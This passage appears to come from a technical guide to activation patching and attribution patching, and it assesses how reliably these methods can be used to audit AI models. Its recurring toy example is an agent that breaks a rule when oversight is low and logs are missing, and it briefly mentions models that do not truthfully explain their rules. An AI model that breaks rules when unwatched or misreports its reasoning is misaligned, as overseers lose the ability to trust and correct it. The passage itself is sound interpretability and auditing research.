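In the example, putting this activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run raises the logit difference by 3. This result specifies the model, both prompts, the component, the replacement value and the measure, so anyone with the model's weights can repeat the experiment and check whether the increase is 3. The claim that the landmark's name was "the most important feature" can't be checked this way.

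Although patching is precise, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a positive result concerns only the difference between the two prompts, and does not extend to prompts unlike them. If the Colosseum sentence is paired with one about the Louvre, patching finds components that deal with the landmark, and if it is paired with its Italian translation, patching finds components that register the language. If the two prompts end in "is in the city of" and "is in the country of", patching finds components that determine which fact the model looks up. None of the three experiments finds everything the model needs to answer "Rome".

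A null result needs even more care, because the patched state may hold the relevant information even if the output doesn't change. The model may store that information in two places, and either copy may be enough to produce the output. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to these methods for non-experts, states that an unchanged output means that the model encoded the information elsewhere, but that does not follow.

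### Removal and restoration

The toy model of the policy-violating agent, f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.3·x₃, has this kind of redundancy. Suppose its three features are internal components. A researcher can start from the full run (1,1,1) and remove components, or start from the baseline run (0,0,0) and restore them.

| Change | Output before | Output after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove low oversight (x₁) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
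| Remove missing logs (x₂) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Remove urgency (x₃) | 1.3 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| Remove low oversight and missing logs | 1.3 | 0.3 | −1 |
| Restore low oversight | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Restore missing logs | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Restore urgency | 0 | 0.3 | +0.3 |

Removing one component at a time ranks urgency first, while restoring one at a time ranks it last. So intervention results can also disagree when someone turns them into rankings. The seven rows themselves are all true and consistent with each other, because each gives the run's starting point and what changed.

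Heimersheim and Nanda call removal "noising" and restoration "denoising". Removal tests whether a component is necessary to keep the behaviour, and restoration tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. If either of two components is enough, as in the toy model, restoring them one at a time finds both and removing them one at a time finds neither. If the model needs both, the reverse holds. For example, if an agent breaks a rule only when oversight is low and it has the tools to do so, removing either condition stops the violation, but adding only one to the baseline does not cause it. An auditor rarely knows in advance how the components combine, so it is safer to run both tests.

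Components in real networks also form chains, unlike those in the toy model. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the logit for "Prize". The corrupted prompt replaces both words with random ones. Restoring the neuron's activation alone brings back the answer, because the saved value already includes the head's effect on the original prompt. Restoring the head alone does nothing. Removal shows that the answer depends on the head, the neuron and both words. Someone who relied only on restoration could conclude that the head plays no part.

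### The corrupted prompt and the output measure

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the results depend on choices that researchers often treat as details. One is whether to corrupt a prompt by swapping the key words for similar ones or by adding random noise to the vectors that represent them.

One experiment on GPT-2 XL used 145 pairs of factual prompts and restored MLP layers in groups of five at the last token of the subject. When the prompts were corrupted with noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which fits an earlier claim that the model recalls facts in its early-middle layers. When they were corrupted by swapping words, the peak was not prominent. Across different group sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words. In some arithmetic tasks with another model, however, swapping gave the more concentrated pattern.

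Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words in the prompt rather than adding noise where possible, because noise seems to damage the mechanism being studied as well as removing the information. In the sentence "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small uses certain attention heads to copy the right name, Mary, to the end. On ordinary prompts, these heads gave the right name 58% of their attention. Swapping words preserved this pattern, with the two names exchanging roles, while noise split the attention almost evenly, 26% to 21%. Zhang and Nanda then restored the earlier heads that direct the copying heads' attention. This closed the whole gap after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

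The results also depend on which words are changed. Changing the second mention of John made patching miss most of the three main copying heads, while changing the first mention of John and the name Mary let almost every version of the method find all three.

The output measure can also change the ranking of components. Raising a logit by 2 multiplies the odds of that answer by about 7.4, which raises a probability of 0.1% to only 0.7% but raises a probability of 25% to 71%. The same change in logit can therefore look small or large in terms of probability, depending on the starting point. In the factual prompts with swapped words, the last token of the subject had 4.33 times the effect of the middle ones when Zhang and Nanda measured probability, and 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference.

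Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. After a swap, the model gave the original right name an average probability of only 3%, so no patch could lower that average by more than 3 percentage points. One head known to lower the right answer had an effect of −2.2 points, which fell short of the cutoff of −2.7, although the logit difference detected it. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that the logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that simply damages the model makes it less sure of the wrong answer, which looks like progress towards the right one. They suggest computing several measures and checking the two logits separately.

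Finally, the effects of patching layers separately do not sum to the effect of patching them together. When Zhang and Nanda restored three, five or ten neighbouring layers together, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the layers' separate effects. A researcher who attributes a group's effect to its middle layer will therefore overstate that layer's effect.

These choices allow the same selective reporting as the settings of an attribution method, so the auditor should again commit to them in advance. Patching has the advantage that a bad choice often has measurable effects, such as the scattered attention in the noised runs.

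### Backup components

Removing a component can cause others in the network to compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda report that when a name-copying head in GPT-2 small is disabled, a backup head that normally doesn't do the task takes over. In another study, backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, a component that normally adds 1 to a logit would appear to add only 0.3.

This is a serious problem for a developer who says that a component plays no role because removing it changed nothing. It matters less to someone looking for active components, since 30% of a large effect is usually still visible. The researcher can also remove the component and its suspected backups together, as with low oversight and missing logs in the toy model. But that requires knowing which backups to include, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

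### States the model never produces

A patched run combines an activation from one prompt with everything else from another. If the two never occur together in ordinary use, the output may provide little evidence about normal behaviour. Interventional Shapley values have the same weakness when features are correlated.

Researchers can reduce the mismatch by using closely matched prompts, and they can also test for it. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) provides software that learns the usual spread of activations from ordinary data and flags patched activations far outside it. The software classes a flagged patch as harmless if it has little effect, but a patch with a large effect may have triggered some unrelated mechanism. This check can miss the mismatch when the researcher replaces a component's whole output, because the new value comes from a real run and is unusual only in combination with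 the surrounding activations. To catch such cases, an auditor would have to apply the check to later layers as well.

### Patching a single direction

A component usually carries several kinds of information at once, so researchers often want to replace only one of them. They patch along a direction v in the space of activations. If p is an activation's coordinate along v, then

patched activation = original activation + (p from the other run − p from this run) × v

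Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can mislead. Their example is a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

The unit h₁ varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The unit h₂ has a connection but is always 0 in normal runs, so h₃ alone determines the output. Patching a run with x = 1 from a run with x = 5, along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The patch used the variation in h₁ to push h₂ to a value it never otherwise takes, so the result wrongly suggests that this direction stores the input.

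They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small when it had to complete a sentence with the right name. They used optimisation to find the direction whose replacement most changed the model's choice of name, once in an MLP layer and once in the residual stream. The figures are the average fall in the model's preference for the right name, and a fall of more than 100% reverses that preference.

| What they replaced | MLP layer | Residual stream |
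|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part judged unable to affect the answer | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three results are similar, which suggests that the model uses that direction. In the MLP layer, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. Replacing the whole layer's activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The researchers even found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

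Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test in the table's second row can reject a correct answer. They apply the test to the toy network's h₃, which everyone agrees carries the input. Patching h₃ from x = 5 gives an output of 5, but the patch gives only 1.8 once they remove the part of the direction that cannot affect the output. They also point out that the patch in GPT-2's MLP layer changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they see as a failure to find any relevant structure. They consider "illusion" the wrong word for effects like these, which they see as facts about how networks represent information.

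Their counterexample shows that removing the disconnected part is not a reliable test on its own, but it does not explain why replacing the whole MLP activation had no such effect. Makelov and colleagues admit that two signals in the layer that normally cancel out could explain this, but they consider it unlikely, partly because of the result with random weights. The two groups agree on what happens when someone applies the patch but disagree about whether the model uses that direction when nobody intervenes. An auditor who claims that the model does use it should at least report the effect of replacing the whole component alongside the effect of patching the direction.

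### Where an effect is located and where an edit works

If patching shows where a model stores a fact, that should be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, recalled correctly. For each fact, they added noise and measured how much restoring the activations of each group of MLP layers brought back the right answer. They then edited one layer's weights to make the model give a false answer, and scored how well the edit worked.

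The patching effect explained 1.6% of the variation in editing success, the choice of layer explained 94.7%, and the two together explained 94.8%. At layer 6, the editing method's default, facts with a larger patching effect were slightly harder to edit.

This would undermine patching if its purpose were to predict the best place for an edit. But patching tests whether restoring a state from the original run brings back the right answer, while editing tests whether some change at that layer can force a new one. Makelov and colleagues explain that an edit can succeed where patching does not, because it can open a path through a layer that normally has no role in recalling the fact. Hase and colleagues still regard this kind of patching as a reasonable way to locate information. When they redesigned the edit to resemble the patching experiment, with a noised prompt and the true answer as the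 target, the two results were related, although the choice of layer still affected the edit's success far more than the patching result did.

The gap also means that a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited location controls the behavior. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 attention heads. They chose the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true from false answers, and trained the most effective edit they could find at those heads. This edit made the model about as truthful as training that wasn't restricted to particular heads, but trained edits at 16 random heads were often just as effective. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and editing a single head was enough in five cases.

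These edits were trained, so they had far more freedom to produce the desired behaviour than a patch that copies a value from another run. The result is therefore a stronger reason for caution about directions that researchers find by optimisation than about replacing a whole activation. Wang and Veitch's control is still a good one for any patching experiment, because if randomly chosen components give the same effect, the effect is not specific to the chosen one.

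### Whether an explanation of the internals is unique

Since five heads can be interchangeable, a behaviour may have no single location. A network can also have several equally good descriptions. Srinivas argues that internal features are arbitrary because an invertible transformation can scramble a layer's activations without changing what the model does, as long as the next layer undoes it.

Take a layer with two units, p and q, whose sum is the output. An equivalent network could store u = p + q and v = p − q instead, and output u. Suppose that both p and q are 0 in one run and 1 in another. Patching from the second run into the first gives:

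| Patch | Change in output, units p and q | Change in output, units u and v |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | 1 | 2 |
| Second unit | 1 | 0 |
| Both units | 2 | 2 |

The two networks give the same output for every input, although both units contribute to that output in the first network and only one does in the second. Patching the whole layer also has the same effect in both networks.

A second kind of ambiguity remains even when the weights are fixed. Wu and colleagues give the example of the computation x − x + x, which copies its input in two ways, so two accounts of how it copies x can both be right.

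Neither problem makes a patching result false, because the effect of replacing a particular activation in the audited network is a measurable fact. The uniqueness problem casts doubt on the further claim that this activation is the one place where the model keeps, say, its estimate of how closely people are watching. Another description may fit the same results. The auditor can decide between two descriptions only by finding an intervention for which they predict different outputs. If there is no such intervention, the choice makes no difference to any prediction about the model.

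### Direct contribution and patching effect in reward models

Attribution scores for internal components can also conflict with patching. Nadaf compared the two in reward models, which score a language model's responses during training and so shape its behaviour. The score is a linear function of the final state of the residual stream, and that state is a sum of the outputs of all the components. Each component therefore has an exact direct contribution:

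direct contribution of component c = w · (output of c)

where w is the list of weights that turns the final state into a score. This is not a gradient. It counts only what a component adds straight to the final sum, and leaves out its influence on later components. Patching measures both.

For a pair of responses that tested helpfulness, the two methods gave completely different top components in Skywork, a reward model with 32 layers numbered from 0:

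| Rank | By direct contribution | By patching effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP, layer 31 (5.60) | MLP, layer 0 (30.31) |
| 2 | MLP, layer 30 (1.90) | MLP, layer 1 (11.53) |
| 3 | MLP, layer 29 (0.91) | Attention, layer 0 (6.09) |

Across all 64 components, the rank correlation between the methods averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for a second reward model, ArmoRM. These averages are rough because Nadaf ran the patching on only one pair of responses for each of three qualities (helpfulness, correctness and safety). The pattern also varied; for correctness, attention in the middle layers had the largest patching effects in Skywork.

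Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, arguing that parallel paths can compensate for the loss of a late layer but not for the loss of an early one. This explanation is incomplete, because layer 31 is the last layer, so no later component can compensate for it. Another possibility is that the last MLP adds a similar amount to the score of both responses. Its direct contribution would then be large, but swapping its output between the responses would change little.

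The large early effects are weak evidence of where the model judges helpfulness, because replacing the first MLP layer's output at every token changes much of what the later layers receive. The effect of 30.31 is nearly five times the average score difference between more and less helpful responses, which is 6.4. The pair may have been exceptional, or the patch may have put the model into a state that no real response produces. The two responses also use different words, so their tokens don't correspond one to one as they do in well-matched prompts.

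The comparison is good evidence that an auditor should not report a direct contribution as a causal effect. It is weak evidence about how often the two conflict, and Nadaf did not test gradient-based scores here. The comparison also shows why researchers want a faster substitute for patching. For one pair of responses, patching all 64 components took about 30 minutes on a single high-end chip, while computing the direct contributions took about ten seconds.

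### From an internal state back to an input feature

Most claims in an audit are about inputs, for example that an agent broke a rule because its prompt included the sentence "Nobody reads the logs." The direct test is to change that sentence and compare the outputs. Patching then adds information about which internal states carry the effect. If copying one activation from the "nobody reads the logs" run into the "someone reads the logs" run raises the score for a violation, then some difference between the prompts can affect the score through that activation. If the prompts also differ in tone or length, patching alone does not show which difference was responsible.

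Patching an internal state can change the output even when the output does not depend on the input feature. Suppose two components, h₁ and h₂, both hold the value of a feature x, and the output is h₁ − h₂. The output is 0 for every x, but patching h₁ alone from a run with x = 1 into a run with x = 0 changes the output by 1. Conversely, if the model carries a feature along two routes and either is enough, patching either route alone can have no effect even though the feature matters a great deal.

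Finding information about a feature inside the model is even weaker evidence that the model uses it. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of two language models answering multiple-choice questions. The classifiers could identify the winning option as soon as the model had processed the last one. But patching the directions that the classifiers used had a negligible effect at that point, and the effect rose sharply only at the opening bracket just before the answer. Replacing the whole activation at the line breaks after the options had large effects in most conditions, so other information at those earlier positions did matter.

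## Attribution patching: a gradient estimate of a measurable effect

Activation patching requires running the model again for every component. AtP\* (Kramár et al., 2024) counts 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position when Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, reads a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Running the model that many times to explain one answer is infeasible. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2022, estimates the effects of all these patches from two forward passes and one backward pass.

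### From a patch to a gradient

Taylor's theorem splits the exact effect of changing an activation from a to a + δ on the measured output M into parts:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M(a)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

∇M(a) is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. H, the Hessian, holds the second derivatives, so the middle term accounts for the curvature of M at the starting point. Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

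estimate = ∇M(a)·δ

In the landmark example, forward passes on the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts give δ for every component. A backward pass from the logit difference in the Colosseum run gives the corresponding gradients. Multiplying each component's δ by its gradient gives the estimated effect of patching that component.

Attribution patching is itself a form of feature attribution. It computes gradient times input for an internal activation instead of a word, with the activation from the other run as the baseline. Unlike most scores for words and pixels, an attribution patching estimate of 0.4 predicts that replacing a particular activation will raise a particular output by 0.4, so a researcher can make the replacement and measure the error.

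In the toy model of the policy-violating agent, f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.3·x₃, first-order estimates can be wrong when two inputs change together. From the baseline (0,0,0), the estimates for restoring low oversight (x₁) and missing logs (x₂) separately are 1 each, and both are correct. Because first-order estimates always add, the estimate for restoring both is 2, but the true effect is 1. From (1,1,1), the estimate for removing both is 0, but the true effect is −1.

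### A saturated component

Smooth functions can go just as wrong. Take the sigmoid, M(a) = σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), and patch a from 6 to 0.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.500 − 0.998 | −0.498 |
| Attribution-patching estimate | 0.00247 × (−6) | −0.015 |
| Second-order term | ½ × (−0.00245) × 36 | −0.044 |
| Estimate with second-order correction | −0.015 − 0.044 | −0.059 |

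At a = 6 the curve is almost flat, so the gradient barely reflects the steep fall further along. The same can happen in attention heads. A head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each token it can attend to, and a softmax turns the match scores into attention weights. Kramár and colleagues point out that when only one key changes, its attention weight is a sigmoid of its match score. The example could therefore describe a head that gives one token nearly all its attention until a patch cuts that to half.

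Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score to catch such cases without running the patch:

reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2·|∇M(a)·δ|)

This is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the estimate. A score near 0 means curvature at the starting point barely changes the estimate, and a score of 1 means the correction is as large as the estimate. Despite the name, a high score is a warning. The sigmoid example scores about 3, far above the thresholds of 0.1 to 0.3 that Zhang and Wang recommend for flagging an estimate.

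The flag doesn't make the estimate accurate, though. The corrected value of −0.059 still misses 88% of the true effect. The score also understates the error, which is about 33 times the estimate.

To handle large patches, Zhang and Wang divide them into equal steps and compute a new gradient and correction at the start of each. In the example, three steps give −0.449 and six give −0.492. But every step needs its own passes through the network, while a single forward pass with the patch in place gives the exact effect, −0.498.

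### Curvature in the rest of the network

M includes everything between the patched component and the output, so H does too. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function is easier to calculate, but when Zhang and Wang used it to correct estimates in three model families, the errors exceeded 750%, worse than with no correction. The curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times the neuron's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). An auditor therefore can't tell whether an estimate is reliable by inspecting the component alone.

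They compute the downstream curvature with a Hessian-vector product. They take the gradient, multiply it by δ and differentiate the result, which gives Hδ without constructing the large matrix H. Their full procedure screens every component with attribution patching, flags those with a high reliability score and corrects only the flagged ones.

In a test on 3,600 components of Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components. These included 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. By these figures, about 3% of the unflagged estimates were also off by more than half.

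A low reliability score doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate, because the score uses curvature only at the starting point. Suppose one component of the toy agent carries all three features, and a patch changes it from (1,1,1) to (0,0,0). The true effect is −1.3, but the estimate is −0.3. The function has no curvature around (1,1,1), so the score is 0, the best possible. Zhang and Wang's error bounds exclude functions with a sharp corner like this one, but a smooth function can approximate this function arbitrarily closely.

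### How accurate the estimates are

Zhang and Wang compared estimates with exact patching in models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were completing a sentence with the right name, recalling a fact, and continuing a phrase such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Their main error measure is the average error of the estimates for the five components with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects.

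| Model and task | Plain estimate | One correction | Correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, later years | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well in some rows but barely helps in others. On Pythia's name task, a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error. On factual recall, even the five-step version left errors about half as large as the range of effects, which is too large to support a claim about how much one component matters.

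Curvature probably does not cause all of this error. Averaging the gradient along the path of a patch, as Integrated Gradients does, must approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. But on Pythia's name task, its error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. The experiments do not identify what else contributes to the error.

The accuracy of the estimate also depends on the type of component and where it is patched. For individual neurons in Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% when the researchers patched the activation function's input and 4.3% when they patched its output. Exact patching gives the same answer at either point, so using the output doesn't change the effect being estimated. The estimates were more accurate still for sparse autoencoder latents. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 latents at each of two layers of GPT-2 Small on the name task, and the plain estimates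 had a correlation above 0.999 with the exact effects. This is encouraging for audits that search through latents, but it is one task in a very small model.

Even when most estimates are good, a single bad one can hide an important component. In GPT-2, an attention head that detects repeated names had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, so a researcher who examined only the top 20 would have missed it. The head's reliability score of 1.32 flagged the estimate as unreliable. The correction moved the head up to 12th place and raised the estimate to 0.404, which was still only about half the true effect.

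An auditor who sees such a flag should usually patch the component instead of correcting the estimate. By Zhang and Wang's count, correcting the estimate for one head takes two backward passes, or ten in the five-step version. Patching that head takes one forward pass and leaves no approximation error.

The correction saves computation only when many components share the same passes. Zhang and Wang describe using one Hessian-vector product for all components, but this product also includes interactions between them. If M = a₁ × a₂ and both activations go from 0 to 1, patching either one alone changes nothing, but the shared product gives each a correction of ½. This is each activation's Shapley value for changing both, rather than the effect of patching it alone.

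### Repairing saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues had earlier traced many missed components to two causes. One is the saturated attention in the sigmoid example. Their repair recalculates the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key, and uses the gradient only from there onwards:

estimate = Σ over attention weights of (patched weight − original weight) × ∂M/∂weight

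In the example, this gives −0.498 instead of −0.015 if the output depends linearly on the attention weight. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less extra compute than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate falls to 0.01. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking a layer that carries part of the indirect effect disrupts the cancellation, so the estimate is no longer close to zero. But taking absolute values removes the sign, so the score can't show whether a component made a violation more or less likely.

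In tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, the method was used only to decide the order in which to patch components exactly. Exact patching exposes false positives because it shows when a component with a high estimate has no real effect. False negatives are harder to detect because components with low estimates never get tested.

To limit that risk, the researchers patch random sets of the remaining components. For each component, they compare the average effect of the sets that include it with that of the sets that don't, then use a statistical test to put an upper limit on the effect they could have missed. The calculation assumes that the effects of components roughly add up. The limit covers only the effect of patching one component at a time, so it can't rule out an overlapping pair like low oversight and missing logs.

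Zhang and Wang report that their correction had a lower error than Kramár and colleagues' method on Pythia's attention heads (1.0% against 2.9%). However, they had to write their own implementation of that method, and their description of its fix for cancellation doesn't match the original. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the method as Kramár and colleagues proposed it.

### Replacing the gradient

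Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, introduced relevance patching, the method that helped auditors most in *Pando* when models did not truthfully explain their rules. It multiplies the difference in activation by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation instead of by the gradient:

estimate = (propagation coefficient) · δ

The coefficient comes from a backward pass that treats certain quantities as constants, so the method takes about as much compute as attribution patching. For example, in the activation function x·σ(x), which many language models use, relevance patching holds σ(x) fixed. At x = −1.28 this function has a gradient of zero, so attribution patching predicts no effect from any patch. Changing x to 0 raises the output by 0.28, which relevance patching predicts correctly. For a change to x = 1, relevance patching predicts a rise of 0.50, but the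 true rise is 1.01.

On 100 prompts from the name task, the researchers measured how well each method's scores correlated with exact patching effects.

| Model and component | Attribution patching | Relevance patching |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, attention outputs | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Small, MLP outputs | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Large, MLP outputs | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Gemma-2-2B, residual stream | 0.391 | 0.769 |
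| Qwen2-7B, residual stream | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Qwen2-7B, MLP outputs | 0.471 | 0.622 |

The improvement for MLP layers in GPT-2 is large. But the correlations were much lower in Qwen2-7B, which is the largest model in the study and still far smaller than the models that safety auditors most need to examine. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the scores are the right size, since doubling every score would leave it unchanged.

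### A repair with a different target

*GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) starts from redundancy inside attention heads. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two tokens that carry the same information. If a patch removes one, the softmax moves the attention to the other and the output stays the same. The gradient for each token is close to zero, and so is the effect of patching it alone.

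The gradient is therefore correct by the standard of single patches. Edin and colleagues still want to credit both tokens, which they compare to two soldiers in a firing squad who each fire a fatal shot. Their method computes the gradient as if the softmax were less sharply peaked, so that the terms no longer cancel. It also adjusts how gradients pass through normalisation and multiplication. In their experiments, it often outperformed other gradient methods on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are measured by removing many features together.

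Zhang and Wang tested the same method against single patches and found it significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. The two results are compatible for the same reason that occlusion and Shapley values differ over low oversight and missing logs. An auditor who uses this repair can no longer check a score by patching one component, and should patch the overlapping components together.

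### Learning the errors from a few exact measurements

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, take a more empirical approach. On a single prompt, the errors of many components tend to have the same sign. The researchers patch a small sample chosen to include components with both high and low estimates, and find the median error c in that sample. They spend the rest of their budget patching the components with the largest estimates. Then

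final value = exact effect, for components they patched

final value = gradient estimate + c, for all others

Measuring 256 neurons per layer in Gemma-2-9B reduced the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with spending the same computing time only on patching the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B, the reduction was 14% to 18%. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons in Gemma, so the correction mainly improves the many small estimates. An auditor looking for the few components behind a violation would gain little from it.

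The choice of sample mattered a great deal. When c came from the components with the largest estimates, the correction increased the average error in eight of nine settings.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to use errors measured on one set of prompts to correct estimates on another. For factual recall, they added each attention head's average error on the earlier prompts to its average estimate on the new ones, which reduced the error of those averages by 75% to 79% without any further patching. On the name task, the same procedure increased the error by 52% in one of the two models. They had again measured mainly heads with large estimates, and they think this selection skewed the correction.

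### A robot model with the wrong sign

Attribution patching can succeed on one model and fail on a similar one. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instructions by substituting a synonym, substituting a more general word, reversing a direction such as "left", naming an object that wasn't there, or deleting the instruction. For each layer of the part that generates movements, they estimated how a patch would change the model's prediction error, measured against a recorded demonstration. They then patched some of the layers to check the estimates.

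In GR00T N1.7, the estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the measured effects. In π0.5 the correlation was 0.089, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Reversed directions produced the most serious failure in π0.5. Of the five kinds of change, this one had the largest positive estimates, but its measured effect was negative. In four of the layers, the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the measured effects were between about −0.05 and −0.35. A report based on the estimates would have given the effect the wrong sign and understated its size by a factor of at least 38 in those layers.

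The estimates remained poor even without the reversed directions. The correlation rose only to 0.097, although rank-order agreement improved from 0.097 to 0.251. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that a threshold or saturation might explain the reversal, but they didn't test this. Both models generate movements with transformers trained in a similar way, so an auditor could easily have assumed that an accuracy check on one would hold for the other.

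### When an estimate can stand on its own

An auditor who wants to report that a particular component affected a particular output rarely has a good reason to rely on the estimate. Patching a thousand promising candidates takes a thousand forward passes, which is feasible for most single-token outputs. The auditor can then use the estimate only to choose the candidates, and report the measured effects as evidence. Measuring the effect matters most for claims about direction, because an estimate with the wrong sign would lead the auditor to report that a component encouraged a violation when it discouraged it.

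An auditor can use unverified estimates to support a claim about a large group of components if the auditor has measured the error on a random sample from that group. The sample has to come from the same model and use the same type of component and the same kind of prompts and patches. Suppose an auditor has estimates for 25,000 latents, patches 200 of them at random and finds every error below 0.05. The auditor can then be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of the latents have a larger error, and can report that nearly all latents with an estimate below 0.1 have an effect below 0.15. But 1.5% of 25,000 is 375, so hundreds of latents could still have larger errors, and the auditor can't report that none of them has a large effect.

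Low attribution patching estimates are poor evidence for a developer's claim that a model does not use some internal signal. Components that the model does use also get low estimates when they are saturated, when their effects cancel, or when they have a backup. Even exact patches can miss a component with a backup unless the auditor patches the backup too.

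## Attributions in investigations of misaligned behaviour

An investigator who has caught an AI agent breaking a rule might use an attribution map to form a hypothesis about what led to the violation. The investigator might also cite the map as evidence that the output relied on some feature, or that the agent had a particular motive. Disagreement between maps is a much smaller problem for forming hypotheses than for supporting either of these claims.

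A hypothesis only has to be worth testing. Suppose that an agent's prompt has 200 sentences, that one of them triggered the violation, and that the investigator can test a sentence by rewriting it and running the agent again. Testing the sentences in random order takes about 100 tests on average. If an attribution map ranks the right sentence in its top five 60% of the time, testing those five first reduces the average to about 43. If another map has a completely different top five, the investigator can test those too, which adds at most five tests.

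### A copyright tag on pictures of horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an attribution map that led to the right hypothesis. The paper compares two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs: a deep neural network and a Fisher vector model, an older design that summarises the statistics of small image patches. The network's average precision on horses was 82% and the Fisher vector model's was 80%, so the test scores gave no reason to suspect either.

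The researchers then computed LRP maps. The neural network's maps highlighted the horse and its rider, but some of the Fisher vector model's maps highlighted the bottom left corner of the picture, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed this when assembling the benchmark.

At this point, the tag was only a hypothesis. Adebayo and colleagues later found that maps can highlight a tag even in networks that hardly respond to it. To test the hypothesis, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the pictures:

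| Picture | Copyright tag | Fisher vector model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | Present | Horse |
| Horse | Removed | Not a horse |
| Sports car on a meadow | Absent | Not a horse |
| Sports car on a meadow | Added | Horse |

Removing the tag from a horse picture barely changed the neural network's output. The edits alone can support a claim about what a model relies on, and anyone with the model could repeat them without LRP. The map helped the researchers find which corner to edit.

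The researchers grouped the Fisher vector model's maps for horse pictures by similarity and found four patterns: a horse and rider, hurdles and other riding scenery, a tag in an upright picture, and a tag in a wide picture. Four fifths of the horse pictures don't have a tag, so it would be wrong to report that the model recognises horses only by the tag.

Grouping the maps also exposed a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when inspecting the maps by eye. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding the researchers had added to make the pictures square, which was usually plain blue for aeroplanes. They again confirmed the hypothesis by intervening, this time by changing the padding, which strongly affected the output.

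In the same paper, LRP and gradient maps gave conflicting results for networks that play Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. The networks learned to dig a tunnel at the side of the wall and send the ball through it. LRP maps gave the tunnel more and more relevance as training went on, but gradient maps never gave it any. Lapuschkin and colleagues prefer LRP because its maps are clearer and match the change in strategy. However, the gradient could be close to zero even if filling in the whole tunnel would change the network's prediction. Running the network again with the tunnel filled in would test directly whether the network relies on it.

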